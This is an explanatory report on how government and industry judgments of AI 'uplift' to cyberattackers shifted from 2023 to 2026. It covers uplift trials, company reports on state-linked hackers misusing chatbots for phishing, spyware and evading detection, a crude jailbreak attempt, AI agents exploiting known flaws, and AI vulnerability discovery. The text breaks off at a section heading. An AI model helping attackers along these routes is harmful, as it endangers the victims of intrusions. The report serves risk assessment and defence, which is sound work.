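# How official and industry judgments of AI cyber uplift changed from 2023 to 2026

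## What does AI cyber "uplift" mean, and who judges it?

Cyber uplift is how much more an attacker can do with artificial intelligence (AI) than with other available tools. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write working code and fluent email, both of which are useful for breaking into a computer network. Governments use estimates of uplift when they warn businesses about attacks, and AI developers use them when they decide how to release a model.

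In AI evaluation generally, "uplift" is used more broadly, most commonly for any change in human performance, good or bad, that comes from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Researchers who study misuse define it more narrowly. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues define harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. At least one developer makes the same comparison in its safety rules. Its cyber risk threshold, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

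### The comparison behind the word

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is a person's performance with AI and H is a person's performance without it. A value of 1 means no gain, and 5 means five times the performance. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as performance.

A hypothetical operator without AI attacks 100 companies and breaks into 5 of them in 40 hours. With AI, she again breaks into 5 of 100, but in 8 hours. Her success rate is still 5%, so U is 1 and AI has given her no uplift by that measure. But each break-in now takes her 1.6 hours instead of 8. If she spends the 32 hours she saved attacking more companies of the same kind, at the same success rate, she will have broken into 25 companies by the end of the week.

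*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "throughput uplift" from "capability uplift", which lets people carry out attacks they could not manage before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, richer and better defended victims.

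Skill changes the picture again. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Operator | Without AI | With AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 of 100 in 40 hours | 2 of 100 in 40 hours | A new attacker exists; U has no finite value |
| Competent criminal | 5 of 100 in 40 hours | 5 of 100 in 8 hours | Same success, a fifth of the labour |
| Expert | 20 of 100 in 40 hours | 21 of 100 in 36 hours | Slightly better and slightly faster |

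Vaccaro and colleagues treat the novice's case, where H is zero, as a separate warning sign because AI has turned someone harmless into a threat. Averaging the results of the three operators would hide this change.

Whether novices gain most is unsettled. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI, and all were set the same kinds of break-in exercise. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, so this is at most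 weak evidence that novices gain more.

A contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggested the opposite. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that experienced teams became more productive and less skilled teams did worse. The data came from the company's own contest, and teams in a contest differ in more than their tools. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack with the help of expert estimates and found that AI did not consistently give more help to either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers.

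Measured uplift depends just as much on the tools the attacker already has. Suppose the operator already owned a commercial scanner that cut her 40 hours to 10. AI would then save her 2 hours instead of 32. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. They heard that some control groups had only basic internet search, while others had other software or human experts to consult. The baseline also changes over time. As companies build AI into everyday software, a control group with no AI looks less and less like any real attacker, while one with last year's AI can make each new model look like a small step. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Two findings of "little uplift" made two years apart may therefore describe very different levels of danger. Murray and colleagues avoid this drift by fixing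 their baseline at negligible use of AI, but this means they measure what AI in general has added rather than what the newest model adds.

A model's test score includes no such comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 security challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. To infer uplift from that score, we would need to know which attackers were stuck on those problems and what else would have helped them solve them. UK AISI qualifies its own scores in a similar way. It interprets one result as meaning that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, but only within a fixed computing budget and on tasks like those in the institute's "narrow cyber suite".

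### The attack chain

Security specialists call the sequence of steps in a cyberattack an attack chain. A well-known version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages, but this section uses four broader ones: reconnaissance, first access, movement through the network, and theft or damage. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and catalogued what people wanted from it along the chain.

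*Reconnaissance* means researching a target to find a way in. It is mostly reading, which language models do quickly. Attackers asked models about particular organisations' staff and computer systems, and about published software flaws that might affect those systems.

*First access* usually comes through a person or through software. To get in through a person, attackers send phishing messages, which trick the recipient into opening a file or giving up a password. AI can remove the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give such messages away. To get in through software, attackers need a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its configuration that can let an intruder in, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses that flaw.

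Security specialists sort vulnerabilities by whether a fix exists. A zero-day has none yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about the flaw. Finding one can take an expert months, so a model that did part of the search would save a lot of time. A known vulnerability, or n-day, already has a published fix, but many organisations have not installed it. AI could help attackers exploit the flaw before they do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, observed in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) that the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on unpatched systems was already shrinking.

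*Movement through the network* begins once the intruder controls one machine and wants to reach a more valuable one. This takes many specific commands. People asked AI how to install an Outlook plug-in silently, and for commands to administer Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts in many company networks.

*Theft or damage* is the attacker's goal. Thieves who copy large numbers of files still have to find the few worth money, and attackers have asked AI to pick out the sensitive documents. They have also asked it to automate copying mail from hijacked accounts.

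Help at one stage of an attack may be of little use if the attacker is stuck at the next. A gang that can write perfect phishing emails will not get far if none of its members can work inside a network. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or expertise from attackers, and ask how much AI reduces those requirements.

Agents matter for the same reason. A chatbot can suggest a command, but the operator must type it, understand the error message and ask again. An agent runs the command, reads the error and tries something else, so it can help an unskilled person complete a stage where they would get stuck with a chatbot. Test scores then become a closer measure of uplift, because if a model can finish a task alone, a novice who can start the model can finish it too.

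### Three kinds of evidence

The first kind of evidence comes from controlled tests. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a whole multi-step attack can run safely. Only trials with a control group, like RAND's, measure uplift directly. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to include a condition in which the AI works alone, to separate real collaboration from cases where a person merely passes on the model's answer.

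RAND's follow-up study supports that extra condition. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, with simple prompts and no expert guidance. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had worked for up to eight hours with chatbots based on 2025 models, and almost none had finished the harder challenges. The trial's results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026, because the models available in April were more capable.

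Uplift tests have weaknesses that better models do not fix. The target systems were static, with no defender watching for intruders, and Sperisen and colleagues think useful tests will now need active opposition. The students and professionals who stand in for criminals in trials do not share their motives. Finding no uplift along one route into a network also does not rule out uplift along others.

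Observed misuse is what attackers have tried to do with AI. The public learns about it mainly through threat reports, in which companies describe abuse or attacks seen on their own or their customers' systems. Anthropic, for example, sorted 832 banned accounts by what their owners were attempting. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% had used AI to write malware (malicious software) and 6.5% had used it for help in moving through networks they had already entered. Such figures show what users were trying to do and which stages of an attack interest them. They don't show whether the malware worked, whether it harmed anyone, or whether the same user could have found equivalent code on a forum. They also cover only the people the company caught.

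Incident data records actual harm to victims. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. It is harder to tell whether AI contributed to an attack, since a phishing email doesn't show what wrote it. Identifying the software an attacker used is harder than identifying the attacker, and investigators often cannot do even that. In *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, 26% of the 90 incidents that received specialist support lacked the evidence to link them to any known group.

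### Who judges, and what each can see

No single body has a full view of all three.

Intelligence-based agencies such as the NCSC draw on the broadest evidence. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders can read its conclusions but cannot inspect the classified intelligence behind them.

Test institutes such as AISI see what models can do, sometimes before release, under conditions they control. They do not see attackers.

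AI developers can see prompts that ask for malware, but they can't track the malware once it leaves the chat, so they seldom learn of a victim. They can't see how an attacker uses a model on private machines.

Security companies called in after a break-in have the opposite problem, because they find the malware on the victim's network but rarely have the prompts that might have produced it. Both groups also have products to sell, which is a reason to examine their evidence before relying on their descriptions of it.

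Google is a partial exception because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates breaches. Rodriguez and colleagues used records from both to choose typical patterns of attack, but did not trace particular prompts to particular victims. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and threat analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. Without one, most claims about the effect of AI on real attacks are inferred from what either developers or threat analysts can see.

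### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts attach fixed meanings to their words for likelihood. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the scale, which the NCSC uses in its assessments:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
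| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

A "realistic possibility" is thus slightly less likely than not, which a casual reader might not guess. Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound its basis is. They can judge an event highly likely while having little confidence in their information.

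The yardstick measures probability, not size. When the NCSC wrote in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks over two years, it meant there was at least a 95% chance of an increase of any size. It graded the size of the uplift separately, in a table by type of attacker and stage of attack.

Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should also state whether a key judgment matches or departs from earlier published ones, so readers can check the NCSC's judgments against its previous ones. Companies' judgments are harder to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that AI developers measure uplift with different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so one company may describe uplift as "significant" when another would call it "limited".

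In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to improve techniques that attackers already used, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. In a speech prepared for 3 November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He added that AI had not invented new ways to attack, which is consistent with part of the 2024 judgment. AI developers and security companies also moved from modest estimates towards alarm over roughly the same period. This report examines how that shift happened in under three years and how much of it followed the evidence.

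## Why did companies report little uplift from 2023 to early 2025?

Between March 2023 and January 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google published several reports on how AI was helping hackers. All were fairly reassuring, but they made different claims. OpenAI compared its models with the tools attackers already had and judged the extra help small. Microsoft looked for new kinds of attack and saw none. Google also saw none, but thought attackers were working faster.

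### GPT-4 before its release

The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. OpenAI hired outside security experts to see whether GPT-4 could help find and exploit vulnerabilities. The model could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but it was poor at building exploits for them.

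The experts also asked whether GPT-4 improved on the tools that phishers already used. GPT-4 had trouble listing targets and using recent information in its messages. But it wrote realistic phishing messages when given enough background on a target, and one tester used it to draft emails to the employees of a particular company.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or navigating a network, and that it was worse than those tools at discovering new vulnerabilities. OpenAI expected the model to save some time on routine tasks such as reading logs.

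This was the right comparison for judging uplift, but the evidence behind it was thin. OpenAI did not report scores, a control group or the number of testers for its cyber findings, and experts trying out a chatbot can't show how much it would help a novice. The closest thing to a test of GPT-4 as an agent came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was instead investigating whether the model could copy itself and gather resources unaided. Its tasks included a phishing attack on a chosen person. The centre found the model ineffective at replicating itself, but it tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task).

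### Five state-linked groups

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI published companion reports on hackers who had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft began with servers and other infrastructure that its analysts had already attributed to known groups. It reported the activity it saw there to OpenAI, which looked for abuse on its own platform and closed the hackers' accounts.

The two companies described five groups, all tied to governments. Arranged by stage of attack, their requests were as follows.

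| Group | Reconnaissance | First access | Inside the network, including theft | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (Russian military intelligence) | Satellite communication protocols and radar imaging | None reported | None reported | Handling files, selecting data, running several processes at once |
| Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Think tanks, government bodies and experts concerned with North Korea | Text for targeted phishing; explanations of published vulnerabilities | None reported | Picking out certain user events on a system; web troubleshooting |
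| Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | None reported | Phishing emails, one posing as a development agency and one aimed at prominent feminists | Disabling antivirus software, avoiding detection, sending data out by email | Web and app development, collecting data from websites |
| Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Companies, platforms, security tools and vulnerabilities | Translations and messages, probably to win targets' trust | Advanced commands and deeper access to a system | Writing and debugging scripts |
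| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Intelligence agencies, prominent people and other hacking groups | None reported | Ways to hide processes; interest in particular file types | Fixing coding errors |

Most of these requests are office work. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine and to translate technical papers. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused. Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar may have had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with hacking. The requests in the fourth column are closer to a live intrusion, but Microsoft did not report whether the answers worked on a real machine.

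Microsoft said that neither it nor OpenAI had yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques resulting from the use of AI. It had also found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely, and it described AI as another productivity tool for attackers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) went further and made a direct claim about uplift, saying that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI. The five groups' accounts could not have established this, because a record of someone asking for help with a script doesn't show how long they would have taken without it. OpenAI based the claim on its earlier tests with outside experts and said the accounts were consistent with those results. The system card and the February report are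 therefore not independent findings of low uplift, since they rely on some of the same evidence.

Within hours, the trade press blurred the difference between finding no new attack techniques and finding no advantage for attackers. Virtualization Review's *AI Research* reported that, for now, AI did not seem to be a game-changer that "tilts the scale" towards attackers. A search for new techniques can't settle that, because familiar techniques can also tilt the scale if they become cheap enough.

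### Three tip-offs

By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, many of them propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes three hacking cases, and in each, OpenAI found the accounts after an outsider tipped it off.

SweetSpecter, a group that OpenAI suspected was based in China, sent OpenAI employees phishing emails with an attachment called "some problems.zip". Opening it would have given the group control of the employee's computer. Filters blocked the emails, and OpenAI traced the infrastructure behind them and found ChatGPT accounts that used it too. The account users had asked ChatGPT which versions of a common software component were still vulnerable to a well-known flaw, what subjects would interest government employees, and what to name an attachment so that it would get through.

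CyberAv3ngers, which public reports link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, attacks industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. According to OpenAI, the group's recent attacks include one on a Pennsylvania water authority and one that caused a two-day water outage in Ireland in late 2023. The group asked ChatGPT for default passwords to industrial devices, a list of routers commonly used in Jordan, and ways to disguise malicious code. OpenAI pointed out that attackers would once have found much of this through a search engine. But the group's attacks often depended on default passwords, so even a slightly better search engine helped them.

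The third case involved more substantial help. STORM-0817, an Iranian group, had ChatGPT debug Android spyware that could collect contacts, call logs, screenshots, location and files. It also used ChatGPT to build the server that would receive the stolen data. Another of the group's programs collected details of a person's Instagram followers, and the group appears to have tested it on an Iranian journalist critical of the government.

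OpenAI judged that its models gave CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817 "limited, incremental capabilities", the phrase it had used in February, and it reached much the same conclusion about SweetSpecter. Overall, it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware. It said this was consistent with its assessment that GPT-4o, its main model at the time, did not materially advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities.

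All of this may be accurate, but it doesn't include how much work AI saved the spyware's developers. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that AI tools had cut some steps of its own investigations from days to minutes, but it gave no such estimate for the people it was investigating.

### Gemini and the government hackers

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) had the broadest evidence of the series. Google's threat analysts went through the prompts that known government-backed groups had typed into the Gemini web app. A spokesperson told the author of TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* that the research took place over the course of 2024. The groups came from more than 20 countries and, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*, numbered over 40. ("APT", for advanced persistent threat, is the industry's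 term for a government-backed hacking group.)

Iranian groups used Gemini most. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use and asked about defence experts, phishing text and a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to automate routine tasks. Russian groups used Gemini little, mainly for coding, such as converting public malware into another programming language. North Korean groups asked for help with job applications, probably as part of the country's effort to place workers secretly in Western companies. Writing a cover letter is not a new attack technique, but an applicant who is hired can gain access to a company without breaking in.

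Attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards were crude. One group pasted in a jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules) from the internet and asked for a program to flood a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group gave up.

Google's analysts wanted to know how these groups used AI and whether any of the uses were new. They found "productivity gains" but no novel capabilities, and judged that current models on their own were unlikely to give attackers a breakthrough. They also wrote that generative AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume". They thought it helped less skilled hackers learn and build tools more quickly. For skilled hackers, they compared it to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two widely used toolkits for breaking into systems, which suggests they considered it useful. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, Google's headline finding was that there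 was no capability uplift, but it also reported throughput uplift, which it had not measured.

### What the reports could miss

An analyst looking for novel techniques has nothing to report when AI only speeds up a familiar kind of break-in. To detect the speedup, the analyst would need to know how long such break-ins took before attackers used AI, and none of the companies published those figures.

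The companies also saw only the users they caught. Microsoft started from infrastructure it already knew, OpenAI from tips, and Google from groups it already tracked. A hacker who kept his chatbot account separate from his other equipment would probably not appear in any of these reports. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups at the time, including 50 ransomware gangs, but the five groups it presented as a sample included no ransomware gangs. None of the case studies covered buyers of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. State hackers are experienced and already have good tools, so studying them reveals little about how much AI helps novices.

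Each developer could inspect only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators who appeared to have used, or tried to use, both OpenAI's models and another American lab's. Google's study covered only the Gemini web app, where a person types prompts and reads the replies. This limit mattered more as time went on. Agents usually reach a model through its programming interface, so Google would not have seen even an effective one in this data.

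The companies had a commercial interest in reporting little uplift, but they also published awkward cases, including ones involving spyware. That interest therefore matters less than the gaps in the data and the fact that outsiders could not check the underlying records.

### The agents that did better

The main contrary evidence came from a group of academic researchers who gave GPT-4 tools and let it work alone. Their first paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, appeared in early 2024. The group later said that the paper's targets were toy websites and that every open-source model they tried failed completely.

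Fang, Bindu and colleagues moved to real software in their second paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). They collected 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source programs, more than half of them rated high or critical in severity, and rebuilt each vulnerable system in a sealed environment. Their 91-line program gave a language model a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code. The resulting agent received the published description of each flaw and had to break in.

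GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) at least once in five attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 40%. The nine other models, including OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, exploited none.

The researchers then removed the descriptions, so the agent had to find the flaw before exploiting it. Its success rate fell to 1 in 15. GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five cases but could exploit only one of them.

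They also estimated that an attempt cost $3.52 in computing on average, or $8.80 per working exploit at a 40% success rate. They put the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, which made the agent 2.8 times cheaper. They rightly offered these figures only as an indication of trends, since no human attempted the same tasks. Still, the company reports had no such estimate of saved labour.

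OpenAI's testers found GPT-4 poor at writing exploits in 2023. A year later, Fang and colleagues had it writing them for $8.80 each. They used a later version, with knowledge up to November 2023, and gave it tools and repeated attempts. Many web flaws also need only a short exploit. The two results are compatible, but they show how much judgments of GPT-4 depended on how testers set it up.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf responded to the first paper within weeks. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he argued that claims about automated hacking needed careful study of the data. In April he also rejected the second paper's conclusions, in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), and noted that its set of vulnerabilities was small and mostly in web software. In an article for IBM, Gregory (2024) quoted a practitioner who questioned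 whether the agent had really worked without human help and who thought of language models as a co-pilot for hacking. The same practitioner said the models had become much better guides within six months.

The sample is a problem. It has only fifteen cases, and it excludes Windows and other closed products because the researchers kept only flaws they could reproduce in open-source software. The comparison with older tools is also weak. The researchers reported that two standard scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, scored zero, but they could not run them on several of the flaws and said the scanners could not exploit vulnerabilities by themselves.

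The agent could also search the web, which weakens the claim that GPT-4 was not simply remembering the answers. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after its training data ended, and it exploited nine of those. But if someone had posted a working exploit, the agent might have found and adapted it. That would still help an attacker, but it takes less skill than working out an exploit from a description.

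I think the researchers had the stronger case on autonomy. They supplied the description and the tools, and the agent carried out the steps, about 24 on average and 100 in one successful attack. The agent did not have to choose a victim or avoid a defender, so the set-up automated one part of initial access rather than a whole intrusion.

Researchers were already working on the weakness at finding flaws. Fang and colleagues had suggested that better planning and sub-agents would help, and a later paper proposed a system built that way. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the system succeeded against real-world zero-days, but single agents still did poorly on them.

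The 2024 figures are long out of date as a measure of what models can do. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, without human help. This is Anthropic's own result. The task was harder than the one in 2024, because a patch shows only what the maker changed and a browser is harder to exploit than a WordPress plug-in.

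### Was "marginal" right?

The evidence at the time supported the companies' claim that AI had not given attackers new techniques. Neither the joint investigation by Microsoft and OpenAI nor Google's separate one found an attack method that depended on AI. The companies also limited their claims to the present, with phrases such as "not yet" and "current LLMs". Nobody had a well-documented counterexample from a real intrusion. Fang and colleagues had shown what a model could do in a laboratory, but their results on 15 test systems did not show that attackers were already doing it.

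OpenAI's stronger claim, that its models added little to what ordinary tools could do, was reasonable for a chatbot in March 2023 but harder to defend by October 2024. OpenAI had assessed a newer model by then, but there was also published evidence that GPT-4, with a few tools attached, could turn a public description of a vulnerability into a working exploit for less than the likely cost of an expert. This would help even an attacker who will never find a zero-day. Independent testing was of limited use because AISI only began publishing its tests in 2024.

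The companies did not have enough evidence to call total uplift "marginal", or to estimate it at all. None had measured time saved, and nearly all their cases involved state hackers. In January 2024, the NCSC distinguished the number of attacks from the novelty of their methods, forecasting more attacks by mostly familiar methods. The companies could similarly have said that they had seen no new techniques but did not know how much labour AI was saving.

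Google revised its assessment ten months later, in November 2025, when it reported that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running (Google, 2025). Google still judged uplift by whether attackers were using AI to do something new.

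## When did AI begin to find unknown software flaws, and who checked?

In Fang and colleagues' tests of April 2024, GPT-4 could exploit most flaws when given a description of them but found almost none by itself. That August, an AI system found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its Claude models had found in open-source software by 2 November 2026, of which maintainers had fixed 629. Much of the debate about AI and unknown flaws concerns what happened to the rest.

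### From suspicion to exploit

A search starts with candidates, which are places in the code that a model flags as possible flaws. Whoever runs the search then tests each one by giving the program an input that should trigger the flaw. This works best for memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it. Testing tools detect these errors as they happen, so testers can quickly rule out false candidates. The tools don't detect a logic error, such as a login check that a visitor can skip, so someone has to work out what the program was supposed to do.

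A bug that causes a crash is a vulnerability only if an attacker could trigger it in realistic use and gain something by doing so. Maintainers also need to know whether someone has already reported it and how severe it is, usually on a scale from low to critical. Building an exploit is harder still, because modern browsers and operating systems have defences that stop many memory errors from giving an attacker control. An attacker may need to combine several flaws.

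Anthropic's work on Firefox in early 2026 produced many more bugs than serious vulnerabilities or working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Firefox 112 bugs found by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, all of them real. Anthropic counted 22 vulnerabilities from this work. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of those as high severity. When Anthropic had the model try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

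So a writer could fairly summarize the same project as "AI found 112 flaws", "AI found 14 serious flaws" or "AI could hardly exploit any of them".

### Big Sleep and SQLite

The SQLite flaw of August 2024 came from the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The contest mainly tested for flaws the organisers had planted, but DARPA (2024) reported that the competitors' systems had also found this one real bug, a fairly minor type of crash. Google's researchers decided to search SQLite for something more serious.

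Their agent, Big Sleep, was a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could browse source code and run the program in a debugger. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones by hand, then gave the agent each remaining change with its description and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed (Google Project Zero, 2024). This is easier than an open-ended search because the agent starts with a specific piece of code and a reason to suspect it.

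In the successful run, the agent's first test failed because it relied on a component that was not installed. The agent found a substitute and crashed the program a few steps later. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from, and the agent explained the flaw clearly only after the crash. Google judged the flaw exploitable but did not report a working exploit. SQLite's developers fixed it in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the flaw reached an official release.

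That is good confirmation from outside Google, and the company kept its own claim sensibly narrow, saying it believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The team also tried fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on many generated inputs, but did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. The usual fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had either left out the affected component or used an older version of it. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

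Google announced another SQLite flaw in July 2025. It affected every version before 3.50.2, so it was already on users' machines. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reported a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Google said it had found the flaw before anyone could exploit it. The flaw is publicly documented, but Google is the only source for how close attackers were to using it.

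### A contest with known answers

The final of DARPA's contest, in August 2025, was a cleaner test because the organisers knew where most of the flaws were. They planted 63 in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, notes that the rules banned human interaction.

In the final, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% at the semifinal. They also found 18 real flaws, one of which the affected software's maintainers found and fixed in parallel. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. All were for Java programs and none were for the six real flaws in C, according to the slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.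 Much of the internet's basic software depends on C, which leaves memory safety to the programmer.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. The slides count demonstrating a flaw, patching it, assessing a bug report, or submitting a bundle of these as a task, so $152 is not the average cost of finding a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws they found. That isn't a market price, because the teams were searching the same code and often found the same flaws.

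Language models accounted for $82,000, less than a quarter of the spending. The top two teams combined them with older methods such as fuzzing, while third-placed Theori relied mostly on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The final is therefore stronger evidence of what automated systems containing AI could do than of what language models could do alone.

Planted flaws can also be easier or harder than natural ones. In the same year, the security start-up XBOW put its automated tester to a more commercial test on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their systems. The tester reached the top of the platform's US ranking, though XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before sending them. The ranking is a useful outside check because the companies receiving the reports had no reason to credit false ones. But it rewards volume as well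 as difficulty, so an automated tester can climb it by reporting many ordinary flaws.

### Five hundred flaws, then thousands

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, the shared code that developers use to build programs. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model worked in a sealed test environment with little or no prompting. According to VentureBeat, each candidate flaw went through internal and external security review before disclosure. Such review can establish that a flaw exists, but the libraries' maintainers might have rated many of the flaws as less severe.

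The Firefox project a month later had better confirmation because Mozilla assigned the severity ratings itself. Opus 4.6 found the 14 high-severity flaws in two weeks. Ben Asher and colleagues calculate that this is equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and claimed that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

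Carlini and colleagues describe how Anthropic searched for unknown software flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, connected the model to Claude Code, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and produced either a report with a demonstration or nothing. A final copy filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

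People built this set-up and checked the most severe results, but they gave the model almost no help with the search. The Big Sleep agent had much more help in 2024, when researchers told it which recent code change to examine.

A few of the results were public from the start. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic found it during about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other flaws. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to exploit. A third was a flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines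 in the cloud, but the model could not build a working exploit for it.

More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes of its reports, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check whether it matches the earlier hash. A match proves that the report was written before the hash was published, but not that the flaw was real or severe.

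### How severe were they?

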